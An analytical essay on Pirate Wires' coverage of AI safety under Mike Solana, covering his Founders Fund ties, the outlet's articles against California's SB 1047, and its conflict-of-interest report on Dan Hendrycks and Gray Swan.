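# Pirate Wires' reporting on AI safety under Mike Solana

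## What Pirate Wires is and how Mike Solana runs it

Pirate Wires is an American publication about technology, politics and culture. Mike Solana started it as a newsletter in 2020 and still edits it. He is also chief marketing officer of Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that investor Peter Thiel created. Pirate Wires' writers argued against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and reported on the business interests of Dan Hendrycks, whose nonprofit's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. Solana himself investigated how Google built its Gemini model.

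Much of this coverage concerns effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. EA is a large source of money for AI safety work. The largest EA-aligned grant-maker is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose biggest funder is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Figures in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* imply that Coefficient Giving has given away roughly $4 billion in total.

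Pirate Wires' most enthusiastic readers are on the tech right, the technology investors, founders and writers who combine support for rapid technical progress with right-leaning politics. This group is smaller than Silicon Valley as a whole. *Michael Solana and Mary Harrington*, a Socrates in the City interview about the industry's politics, places the new openness to conservative ideas among the newly wealthy and senior executives, and describes the broader workforce as more politically balanced.

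### From podcast to newsroom

Solana began with a podcast, Problematic, in March 2020. He told Reason magazine (Suderman, *Mike Solana Wants You to Commit Thought-Crimes*) that he started the newsletter to make money from the podcast and was surprised when the newsletter drew far more attention than the podcast. He first wrote about the technology press, which he thought was full of people who hated the industry and the people in it. He later covered San Francisco politics, content moderation and Twitter.

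Solana turned his one-man newsletter into a company after raising a round of financing, which he dates to around the end of 2022 in *We Are the Media Now* (Solana, 2024). He hired writers and editors and moved from Substack to his own website. Reletter's *Pirate Wires*, an early directory entry, lists Brandon Gorrell, River Page and Sanjana Friedman alongside him. Later editors include Blake Dodge, Riley Nork, Harris Sockel, G.B. Rango and Ashley Rindsberg, who is best known for a series on Wikipedia.

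The company publishes several newsletters. In *About Us*, Solana describes The Industry, which has carried AI stories, as covering "the business (and drama) of technology". The White Pill runs optimistic stories about science and engineering, and Dolores Park covers San Francisco politics. The flagship letter has guest posts, features and a regular column by Solana. Solana has also written about AI himself. His review of the year (Solana, 2024) opens with two items on Gemini, the second based on accounts that Google employees brought to him.

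AI was a regular subject by the autumn of 2026. That October, three of the twelve latest posts on the Pirate Wires front page were about it. One covered what the researcher Nick Cammarata had learned about the reasoning inside AI models, and the dispute about whether such knowledge would make AI easier to control. Another followed a data center founder on a "listening tour" of rural Colorado that went "very badly and also very well". The third mocked a small group in the Bay Area who believe that AI will soon kill everyone, and dwelt on their sex lives. Pirate Wires uses "doomer" as a hostile word for people with that fear.

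### Readers and reputation

Pirate Wires has more than 100,000 subscribers. That figure probably counts everyone on the mailing list, though some accounts describe all of them as paying. The number who pay is unknown. When the website opened, Pirate Wires told its "free" and "paid" subscribers separately that their arrangements would carry over, and Reletter lists the newsletter's pricing as "freemium". A subscription costs $20 a month or $120 a year, so 100,000 paying readers would bring in at least $12 million a year at full price, but in June 2024 Solana described the business as "technically succeeding".

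Pirate Wires' standing on the tech right is easier to establish, although some of the warmest praise comes from people close to Solana. Trae Stephens, a partner at Founders Fund, told Business Insider in 2024 that Pirate Wires was "techno-optimistic" and that reading it was like "being inside Solana's brain". Solana had rejected the "techno-optimistic" label a month earlier, writing that he values technology and business as concepts but criticizes technology companies all the time. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir with Thiel, had Solana on his podcast that February and ranked Pirate Wires among the fastest-growing and most influential new media companies (Lonsdale, 2024, *Mike Solana on Exposing Government Corruption, Saving San Francisco*). In November the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, listed a subscription in its gift guide for the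 tech right. Solana had joined its board when it was still called Lincoln Network, according to The Realignment's *Mike Solana Returns*.

Outsiders describe Pirate Wires' politics differently but agree about who reads it. Politico Magazine called it libertarian-leaning, The Guardian called it a conservative newsletter, and UnHerd called it "MAGA-adjacent". The journalist Radley Balko, whom Pirate Wires had criticized, called it a "rich-people-backed platform". Christopher Beam wrote in The Atlantic that it was a must-read for Silicon Valley's "anti-woke crowd", and the magazine's editor, Jeffrey Goldberg, recommended it as a guide to how Trump's supporters in the industry think. The Atlantic later published Solana, as he told readers at the top of Pirate Wires' *Abundant Delusion* (2025).

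The label "libertarian" best fits how Solana describes himself. He told Suderman that libertarianism had been his guiding philosophy since high school, apart from a brief turn to the left in college, and that he met Thiel through a period as an anarcho-capitalist. He departs from the usual libertarian position on foreign policy and China.

### Two jobs, and whose money

Solana has worked at Founders Fund while running Pirate Wires for as long as the publication has existed. In 2022 he was a vice president at the firm, where he ran branding and worked to attract young investors and companies. The firm's team page now lists him as chief marketing officer, in charge of its creative programming, and as the founder of Pirate Wires. Newcomer's *Silicon Valley's Media War* (2025) still introduced him by both titles. When Suderman asked him about writing the newsletter, Solana said the real reason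 was probably that "I'm allowed to do it", since he worked for Thiel and Thiel lets people do strange things.

Solana's jobs overlap most visibly at Hereticon, a Founders Fund conference he organizes and hosts for ideas that polite opinion rejects. In *Hereticon II Apocalypse Ball Day Two Recap*, Solana (2024) told readers that he was running around the event in a tuxedo and a Deadpool mask while his Pirate Wires staff wrote it up with help from student journalists at the Stanford Review. He was open about sending his reporters to cover his other employer's event. In October 2026, the outlet also ran a feature on Thiel's lectures about the Antichrist, with a summary that presented Thiel as wanting readers to "(literally) save the world".

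Founders Fund and Thiel both invested in Pirate Wires, but it is unclear how much. In his 2024 account of the financing, Solana did not name the investors, give a sum or say how ownership is split between him and them.

Which way this tie might pull the AI coverage depends on which AI companies Founders Fund has invested in. Natasha Mascarenhas and Kate Clark reported in The Information's *Some OpenAI Investors Sit Out Share Sale* (2024) that the firm agreed in January 2023 to buy OpenAI shares from existing holders at a $29 billion valuation. When OpenAI arranged another sale at $86 billion late that year, Founders Fund bought no more, and it was largely avoiding generative AI. It had, however, led a $100 million round in 2019 for Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. It invested in Anthropic much later, as one of several firms that co-led the company's $30 billion round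 in February 2026.

During the fight over SB 1047 in 2024, Solana's employer had a financial interest in at least one company that the bill would have regulated, and the price of those shares had roughly tripled since the firm agreed to buy them. Any commercial motive would have been to oppose the bill. That motive looks fairly weak, since the firm was investing little in the boom. It is also nearly impossible to detect, because a lifelong libertarian who dislikes activists inside technology companies would have opposed the bill even if his employer had no stake.

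After February 2026, the two motives would lead to somewhat different coverage. Anthropic is the leading AI company with the closest links to effective altruism, although its executives play them down. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the company's statements with some of those links. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired that she does not identify with the term. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of the movement's most prominent philanthropic organizations and joined Anthropic in January 2025. An investor in Anthropic has little to gain from ridicule of effective altruists or people who fear AI, yet Pirate Wires was still publishing it that autumn. This is weak evidence that the motive is conviction rather than investments. The evidence would be stronger if the target had been Anthropic itself rather than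 a Bay Area subculture.

Bloomberg's *Thiel's Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026) reported that $1.5 billion of the firm's new fund for later-stage companies came from its own senior managers and employees, including Thiel. Solana may or may not have contributed. If he did, he has a financial interest in the firm's investments beyond his salary.

### The argument over independence

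In his October 2024 profile, which RealClearBooks excerpted as *The Most Opinionated Man in America*, Beam asked whether Silicon Valley funding might have too much influence on Pirate Wires. Solana answered that the company is fully independent.

That answer has some merit. Solana can point to years of hostile coverage of Apple, Google and the old management of Twitter, and his sources at Google gave him a story that embarrassed one of the world's largest AI developers. But a hostile story about Google does Founders Fund very little harm. Tough reporting on a company in the firm's own portfolio would be much better evidence, and Solana's 2024 essay gives no obvious example of it.

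That essay also suggests that Beam's question applies well beyond Founders Fund. Solana asked rich readers in the industry to buy 20 gift subscriptions each and invited the heads of famous technology companies to contact him about subscriptions for their teams, but most of all he wanted their scoops. He wrote that withholding information from a "value-aligned company" amounts to starving it, and he promised to keep defending technology leaders whom the press unjustly maligned. An editor who depends on one circle of people for both revenue and news has reason to stay on good terms with them, whoever his investors are. Most trade publications have some version of this problem, though few offer so openly to defend an industry's leaders while asking them for subscriptions and scoops.

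Pirate Wires discloses some conflicts of interest. In December 2024 it reported that employees of Kalshi, a prediction market, had secretly paid social media personalities to accuse the head of Polymarket, a rival, of crimes. It disclosed in the story that Polymarket advertised with Pirate Wires. When Solana left Substack, he praised the company and mentioned that he was an investor in it.

The practice is less consistent where AI companies and Founders Fund are concerned. *We Are the Media Now* opens with a defense of Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, against two critical TechCrunch articles, which Solana calls "hit jobs". He never mentions Founders Fund or its investment in Scale. His page introducing the outlet gives his title as editor-in-chief and leaves out his job at Founders Fund. Neither text is a reported story about AI safety, and Solana's employment is no secret.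 Still, the Wang passage doesn't tell readers that Solana's employer had money in Wang's company, which is the same sort of fact that Pirate Wires disclosed in the Kalshi story.

### How far the coverage is Solana's

When the website opened, Solana wrote that he had hired his staff "to help me cover the stories I found interesting and necessary". Two of his stated rules are to follow his own taste and to publish what he would want to read. He also thinks that readers trust a publication more when its writers share their biases, and he rejects neutrality as an editorial stance: "When a man stands for everything, he stands for nothing." Together with his column and his own reporting on Google, these statements leave no real doubt that he sets the publication's agenda and style.

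The evidence that Solana controls particular stories is weaker. In the same passage about taste, he wrote that the outlet becomes more popular the more his writers, too, follow their own interests, which sounds more like an editor who recruits people he agrees with than one who dictates copy. Stephens's line about Solana's brain describes the experience of reading Pirate Wires, not who assigned or rewrote anything. Staff articles on "doomers" share the jeering voice of Solana's essays, but a writer could have picked that up from the house style or already had it. Evidence that Solana shaped a given AI story would have to come from a byline, an editor's note or a staff member's account of how it came about. It would take considerably more to show that Founders Fund did.

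## The case against California's AI safety bill

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes such as a mass-casualty weapon or a crippling cyberattack. Pirate Wires published two long articles against it that summer. In *California's Controversial AI Bill*, published on July 17, Sanjana Friedman gave software developers a "cheat sheet" to the text. In August, Dean W. Ball, a policy researcher and outside contributor, tried to explain why Wiener kept defending a bill that so much of the technology industry hated.

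The strongest case against the bill begins with the disagreement among leading scientists about what harm a frontier model could enable. Given that disagreement, companies would have to vouch for their models' safety based on a guess, and appointed officials would review that guess. Because the bill covered anyone doing business in California, one state's legislature would in effect set the rules for the whole country. Those rules would fall hardest on developers who publish their models for anyone to download, since they can't withdraw a model once it has been downloaded.

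Much of this was a fair reading of the bill as it stood in July, but it had less force by September. Ball never had much evidence for his account of Wiener's motives.

### The bill in July

Friedman's summary is mostly accurate. It describes the July 3 version of the bill, which LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) reproduces. That version applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3×10^25 operations. Friedman put the largest training run to date, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5×10^25 operations, and expected several models to pass the 10^26 threshold within a year or two. Two days later, a law firm's briefing, Orrick's *California Looks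 to Regulate Cutting-Edge Frontier AI Models* (2024), also reported that no publicly disclosed model had reached that threshold, and concluded that the bill was unlikely to affect most businesses.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. Every year the developer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and from 2028 it had to hire an outside auditor. A five-member Board of Frontier Models would oversee a new Frontier Model Division, which would review the certifications and, from 2027, reset the computing thresholds.

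Friedman's clearest error concerns "safety incidents", which developers would have had to report to the state within 72 hours. She wrote that an incident could include a model acting other than at a user's request, "regardless of whether this behavior is deleterious or not." The bill counted such behavior only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Her reading would have required a developer to report an AI agent that deleted the wrong file, but the bill required a report only if the mistake made mass casualties or enormous damage more likely. The qualifier also appears in the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), so it wasn't a late addition that she could have missed.

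Friedman's description of the sworn statement is harder to judge. She wrote that "AI researchers" would have to swear that their models posed no unreasonable risk, and she borrowed a question from Andrew Ng, a former head of Google Brain, who asked how researchers could swear to that when they disagree about which harms are possible. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed the statement, certifying compliance with the bill's requirements. One of those requirements was a flat ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so Friedman could fairly say that the signer would be swearing, in effect, that the model posed no such risk.

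She leaves out the legal standard for perjury. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a Brookings commentary sympathetic to the bill, explains that a person commits perjury in California only by willfully stating something they know to be false. Wiener had made the same point to Y Combinator, a startup accelerator that had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse: "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." The certification also had to include an assessment of the risk that the company's precautions would fail, so a company could acknowledge uncertainty. Still, Brookings mentions a worry that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the provision, and a cautious executive might hesitate to swear to such a vague standard even if a conviction was unlikely.

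The fines made the vagueness matter more. Under the July text, the attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, even if nobody had been harmed. The developer of a model just over the $100 million threshold could face a first fine of about $10 million over a disagreement about what counts as reasonable. Friedman mentions neither these percentages nor the ban on release, though both would have helped her case, so her mistakes look more like haste than a plan to frighten developers.

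She is also a little too alarmed about the new regulators. She repeats a claim by the Context Fund, an AI policy group, that the bill would give "unelected" officials "unilateral power" to set and enforce safety standards. The board members would have been appointees, but the governor's three picks needed Senate confirmation and had to come from the open-source community, industry and academia. The division could issue guidance, but only the attorney general could sue a developer over its safety precautions, and a court would decide. The division also couldn't change thresholds entirely "as it sees fit", as Friedman put it, because the $100 million floor was written into the bill. She could have pointed out that the July text set no dollar floor for fine-tuned models, a real gap that could in principle have let regulators lower that threshold until it covered small companies.

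### What changed in August

Friedman wrote that the bill was "unlikely to undergo significant further modification". Four weeks later, Wiener rewrote much of it. Nathan Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He was a lawyer for the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety (CAIS), so he had an interest in making the bill sound mild. But the final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), confirms his main points.

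| | July text | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Annual filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, no perjury penalty |
| Regulator | Five-member board and a new division | Nine-member board; an existing agency takes the division's main tasks |
| Civil penalties | For any violation | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
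| Fine-tuned models | 3×10^25 operations | The same, and a cost above $10 million |
| Shutdown | Covered models, with no mention of control | Covered models the developer controls |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

The amendments removed the perjury penalty and most of the new bureaucracy, two of Friedman's main complaints. Brookings considers the limit on lawsuits, which Anthropic had requested, the most significant change and thinks it greatly weakened the bill. The final version was stricter in a few places. Audits would start two years earlier, and companies would have to publish redacted copies of their safety protocols.

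Ball wrote *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* after these amendments, since it mentions Nancy Pelosi's opposition, which she announced on August 16. He acknowledged "many revisions" but said the basic structure was the same. He described the bill as making developers liable for "major crimes committed using their models by third parties". This description omits the most important condition, that the developer must have failed to take reasonable care.

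### Open-source models

Ball's best argument is about open-source models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run or modify the model. He predicted "the gradual death of frontier open-source AI". He argued that liability would make it riskier to release a powerful model, and that the state's guidelines would probably demand things that open-source developers cannot do. He cited federal guidelines on AI misuse that, he said, already made such demands.

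The bill's wording supports him more than he notes. If a stranger used less computing power than the threshold to fine-tune a copy of an open model, the copy still counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer had to have safeguards to keep it from causing critical harm. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut people off, but it can't do this for copies that others run once it has published the weights. Brookings reports that determined users can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

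Other opponents made a weaker argument. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford AI researcher, said the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, because nobody can switch off a model that others have downloaded. In June the Assembly committee's analysts had assured the open-source community that the requirement covered only models a developer controlled. Brookings finds the bill's wording at that time ambiguous, but the August amendments made the analysts' reading explicit.

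"Death" is still an overstatement. The bill did not cover open models below its thresholds, and ordinary negligence law may already punish the careless release of a dangerous model. The bill would have discouraged companies from publishing models that could help someone build a weapon, which was largely its purpose. In August 2024 nobody, including Ball, knew how many harmless releases it would also have discouraged, because that depended on how juries and nervous company lawyers would interpret "reasonable care".

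### Ball's explanation of Scott Wiener

Ball devotes most of his essay to why Wiener, who had ambitions to represent San Francisco in Congress, would alienate the industry that matters most there. He argues that effective altruists had influenced Wiener for years, and that California's legislators see themselves as the nation's technology regulators.

His story starts after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when legislators felt they had to do something about AI. Almost all the groups working on AI policy, he writes, were run by "doomers" and drew their people and money largely from effective altruism. The Senate then heard from others in AI forums with more than 150 participants, and the report that followed largely advised against rushing into onerous rules. Wiener instead turned to CAIS, which had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and which, according to Ball, drafted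 the bill "in all but name".

Ball's best quotation supports the opposite reading just as well. Calvin had said that CAIS set up its lobbying arm after inquiries from policymakers, "including Senator Wiener", which suggests that Wiener was already interested in AI policy. CAIS also wasn't the only group to take a position on the bill. By June the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress all opposed it. Another of its co-sponsors, Economic Security California Action, belongs to a network that Friedman describes as mainly concerned with corporate power and guaranteed income. And if CAIS did write the bill, it settled for far less than it wanted. By Ball's own account, it had proposed stringent rules for models trained with 10^23 operations, a thousandth of SB 1047's threshold.

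Ball finds older ties between Wiener and effective altruism in housing policy. Wiener has championed the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which campaigns for more homebuilding, since at least 2018. Ball cites Wikipedia for the claim that Open Philanthropy was the movement's first institutional funder, and he puts its donations at around $5 million. The nonprofit California YIMBY had received $500,000 of that by the time it sponsored SB 10, a housing bill by Wiener that became law in 2021. Ball concludes that Wiener and effective altruists had been in touch for years and that it is "not surprising" they agree about AI.

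This is the weakest part of the essay. The grants went to housing groups, not to Wiener, and Ball cites no meeting, message or favor that connects them to AI. A senator and a foundation can both want more housing in San Francisco without influencing each other on other issues. To show influence, Ball would need something like a change in Wiener's views after he dealt with the funder, or a concession that only the funder wanted. The August amendments don't settle the question. Wiener's concessions to industry seem to count against Ball's theory, but one of the companies he accommodated was Anthropic, which has its own links to effective altruism.

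Ball is right that much of the technology world opposed the bill. He lists hundreds of academics, among them Ng, Li and Yann LeCun, along with venture capitalists, most startup founders, the big technology companies and the Democratic members of Congress Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Pelosi. But his claim that "almost all other relevant parties outside the Effective Altruism community" had been against it for months seems too broad. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'*, reported that national figures had both praised and criticized the bill. State legislators are surely relevant parties too, and the Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 and the Assembly passed it 48 to 16, according to FastDemocracy (2024).

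Ball's claim is also hard to disprove, because he tends to count supporters as part of the effective altruist camp or as people lending it credibility, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field. He could have said the same of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told Newsom in a letter quoted by techyes that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk is harder to classify. He owned an AI company when he endorsed the bill in late August, but he had worried about AI for years. The clearest counterexample is SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, which endorsed the bill in September. Ball probably wrote too early to consider Musk's endorsement or the union's.

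Ball's other explanation is better. He thinks Wiener wanted a "Sacramento Effect", with companies everywhere following California's rules because they can't afford to leave its market. He quotes a European Union official who said that three California bills, including SB 1047, would together cover 70 to 80 percent of what is in the EU's AI Act. He also quotes Wiener on net neutrality: "Congress won't act. It's why we handle tech regulation in CA." A senator who says this publicly has reason enough to defend an AI bill, so the grants to housing groups add nothing to the explanation.

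### Uptake, veto and later bills

At least one other writer on the tech right, Brian Chau, preferred the part of Ball's essay about effective altruism. In his newsletter From the New World, he quoted the essay at length to argue that the movement was out of step with the country. He kept the claim that effective altruists had long influenced Wiener through housing but cut the grant figures, which were Ball's main evidence for it. He also left out the discussion of Brussels and the "Sacramento Effect". He then defined AI safety as "the fusion of Effective Altruism and pre-existing political interests to control AI". Chau had already made a similar argument in Reason, where he named Moskovitz and other rich donors as the movement's backers. He used Ball's essay as support and did not get the idea from Pirate Wires.

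Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The law firm Foley (2024) singles out his concerns about which models the bill covered. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. This is nearly the opposite of Pirate Wires' complaint, since it suggests covering more models. He also agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", in a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributes the veto to industry pressure. Pirate Wires has no noticeable role in either explanation.

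Ball had predicted that if the bill failed, Wiener and the "doomers" would blame billionaires and "dark money", and everyone would be "right where we started". He was wrong about the second part, because Newsom convened a working group whose leaders included Li, one of the opponents Ball had cited, and Wiener drew on its report for a narrower bill, SB 53. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, says the bill requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days, and creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. The CAIS lobbying arm was not among its sponsors. SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, as LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records, exactly a year after the veto.

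Pirate Wires does not seem to have given SB 53 or later AI bills nearly as much attention, although its archive may well hold a shorter piece on them. This evidence suggests that it opposed one bill over one summer rather than running a continuing campaign against AI regulation.

Ball later moved closer to the people he had mocked. According to his *Biography*, he joined the Trump White House, where he was the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan. He then became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, whose board Solana had joined. He also advises METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that in May 2026 he and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, used a piece in The New York Times to call for mandatory safety audits of frontier models. SB 1047 would have required audits too. Ball's call for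 them was only a partial reversal, because his essay had never attacked the audits and he was now asking for federal rather than state action. But in 2024 he had treated fear of catastrophe as the obsession of an insular group, and now he wanted both parties to work on preventing one.

The op-ed also drew the same kind of criticism that Ball had made of Wiener. A hostile commentary, Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, noted that Buchanan advised Anthropic and that Ball's think tank had defended the company against the Pentagon, and called the op-ed a corporate memo from Anthropic. That inference was about as sound as Ball's had been. The next month, Ball took a job leading a new policy team at OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*.

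## The conflict-of-interest report on Dan Hendrycks

Ball supported his claim that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) drafted SB 1047 "in all but name" by citing a story that Pirate Wires had published about a month earlier. In that story, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill*, Gorrell (2024) accused the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, of a potential conflict of interest. Hendrycks was campaigning for the bill, which would push AI developers to test their models, and he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing them. Six days after the story appeared, Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks was giving up his stake.

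The conflict was real, and critics on X had pointed it out before Gorrell did. But Gorrell overstated CAIS's part in writing the bill and had almost no evidence for his suggestion that Hendrycks might gain "enormous power" over the AI industry.

Pirate Wires (2024) dates the story July 19. A sign-up page for the same article gives June 19, which must be a mistake, because Gorrell refers to Gray Swan's public launch "on Tuesday" and the company launched on July 16.

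### The evidence

Gorrell seems to have worked entirely from public material. The full text in Pirate Wires draws on Hendrycks's posts on X, Gray Swan's website, a British government contract and a May podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*. From the podcast, he quotes a guest, Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund, the center's lobbying arm. Most of what Gorrell took from these sources is accurate, but he quotes Hendrycks only from posts and doesn't indicate that he asked him for comment.

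Parts of the story were already in the news. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) had named Hendrycks in June as one of the bill's chief backers, and Fortune (2024) had reported on July 15 that Open Philanthropy funded his nonprofit. Gorrell connected these facts to Gray Swan through a series of claims, some much better supported than others.

| Gorrell's claim | Status | Basis |
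| --- | --- | --- |
| CAIS received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy | Documented | Fortune had already named the funder |
| Wiener contacted CAIS about AI regulation | Documented | Calvin's podcast interview |
| CAIS then created the Action Fund | Documented, but the exact order is disputed | Calvin's interview and his later message to Pirate Wires |
| The Action Fund co-sponsored the bill | Documented | Its own public statements |
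| The Action Fund wrote the bill "in all but name" | Disputed | Calvin says Wiener and his staff made the decisions |
| Hendrycks campaigned for the bill | Documented | A thread on X and his testimony on July 2 |
| Gray Swan's products would suit companies that the bill covered | Inferred | What the products do |
| The bill would create demand for Gray Swan's data | Inferred, and Gray Swan disputes it | Gorrell's reading of the bill |
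| Gray Swan could set safety standards for the industry | Inferred | No direct evidence |

The grants add little to the argument, because they went to a nonprofit and didn't depend on Gray Swan's sales. If anything, they suggest that Hendrycks would have supported a bill like this without any prospect of profit, since CAIS exists to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

The creation of the Action Fund is also less suspicious than it may look as part of such a chain. Besides citing the inquiries from policymakers, Calvin said CAIS wanted an organization that could do more direct policy work than a charity can. American tax law limits lobbying by charities, so many of them have a sister organization.

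Pirate Wires later added two editor's notes. The note about the Action Fund followed a message from Calvin, who said that CAIS created the fund after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". In the revised story, Wiener contacts CAIS, CAIS sets up the fund, and Wiener then asks the fund to co-sponsor. In Calvin's message, at least as the note reports it, Wiener raised co-sponsorship before CAIS created the fund. The difference hardly matters, because Wiener makes the first approach in both versions.

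The other correction is more important. Gorrell had originally written that the bill would let the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state regulator, designate outside auditors. In fact, developers could pick their own, as Calvin explained that August in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*. Pirate Wires fixed the error but kept Gorrell's warning that Gray Swan might control how the industry's safety standards are enforced. The error had made that warning much more plausible, because a company whose co-founder helped with the law might have had an advantage if regulators had chosen the auditors.

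### Who wrote SB 1047

Gorrell writes in the body of his story that the lobbying arm wrote the bill in all but name. His summary above the story, that the arm "helped draft" the bill, is closer to the truth.

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and the outside groups behind it are its sponsors. Calvin said in May that the sponsors had provided technical advice, but that Wiener and his legislative director were very involved and made the final call. Gorrell quoted a version of this, wondered whether the difference was "an issue of semantics", and moved on. In August, Calvin told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, that Wiener had announced his intentions before he approached the sponsors. Calvin said they then put "technical meat on the bones", and that Wiener was "deeply in the details". Wiener likewise says he wrote the bill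 with input from CAIS, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

Both men had reason to play down an interest group's role. In *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, Goldman (2024), a reporter with no stake in the matter, credits Hendrycks with "a big role in drafting" the bill. These accounts are compatible. CAIS probably supplied much of the technical content, and Wiener decided what to keep.

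CAIS wasn't the only contributor to the bill. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten has many effective altruist readers, credits another co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action, with CalCompute, the bill's plan for a public computing cluster.

The conflict-of-interest claim depends mostly on who wrote the parts of the bill that could make money for Gray Swan. Gorrell doesn't trace any clause to Hendrycks. Calvin said in August that guidance and rules for auditors had come from two Assembly committees. If he is right, at least part of the audit system, which is central to Gorrell's argument, didn't originate with CAIS.

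The conflict of interest remains a problem even though Wiener controlled the text, because a senator who makes every decision himself can still depend on his advisers to tell him which precautions a developer needs to take. An adviser who owns a testing company might sincerely overestimate the need for testing.

### What Gray Swan could have sold

Gray Swan launched with two products: Shade, which probes AI models for weaknesses, and Cygnet, a language model built to resist misuse. Gorrell thought both "could be well-positioned" if SB 1047 became law.

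Hendrycks had answered this kind of suggestion on X on July 17, two days before the story. He compared the bill's audits to those of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), saying that an auditor would check whether a company had done what it said it would do, not whether its testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan had no intention or plan to offer the required audits, and that he, as an adviser, wasn't involved in any effort there or elsewhere to offer auditing relevant to the bill.

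Gorrell called these comments "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". His best point was that someone would have to run tests and collect the data before a firm like PwC could confirm that a developer had tested its model. Shade could do that work, so Gray Swan could profit from the bill without auditing anyone. Gorrell also objected that Hendrycks had only denied a plan to offer audits, which left the company free to offer them later. He noticed that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", while Hendrycks had called himself just an adviser.

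Gorrell has the stronger argument. Hendrycks denied that Gray Swan would become an auditor, but it could benefit without becoming one. The dispute over his title also matters, because a co-founder usually owns part of a company, whereas an adviser may have nothing to gain from its sales. Gorrell could only infer that Hendrycks owned part of Gray Swan, but the company confirmed it the following week.

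It is much less clear how much money was at stake. In July, no publicly disclosed model was large enough for the bill to cover, and mandatory audits were more than three years away. Few companies could afford to train a covered model, and those companies might well have built their own tests. But a contract with even one of them could matter a lot to a startup.

Gorrell reads too much into the British contract. The UK government had agreed to pay Gray Swan about £129,000 for work on safeguards and on measuring what AI can do in cyberattacks. Gorrell wrote that this arguably put the company in a good position to "sponsor similar legislation in the UK", but a contract of that size doesn't give a supplier a role in making laws. The contract does show that Gray Swan could find a customer without a law like SB 1047, which slightly weakens the case that the company needed one.

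### The divestment

In a statement on July 25, Gray Swan (2024) took no position on SB 1047 and said that its business model was independent of the bill. It said that its products "are not and will not be designed" to satisfy the audit requirements and that it would not become a compliance auditor. It also said that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and remain as an unpaid adviser "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict".

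The denials again focus on audits and don't rule out that a developer might buy Shade to do the testing the bill called for. The divestment addresses that possibility better, because Hendrycks could not profit from such sales once he had no stake, though he might still have wanted his former co-founders to succeed.

Ball later wrote that Hendrycks announced the divestment "after being covered by Pirate Wires". The order is right, but readers could easily take it to mean that the coverage made him divest. Gorrell's story shows that Hendrycks was already answering critics the day after Gray Swan's launch. The company's statement doesn't mention Pirate Wires, and Goldman attributes the complaint to unnamed critics. Gorrell's story may well have added to the pressure, but nothing shows that it was decisive. In the posts it quotes, Hendrycks was still defending his position, and eight days later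 he had agreed to give up his shares. Ball also wrote that the startup "may well end up providing SB 1047 compliance services" and left out Gray Swan's statement that it would not do audits.

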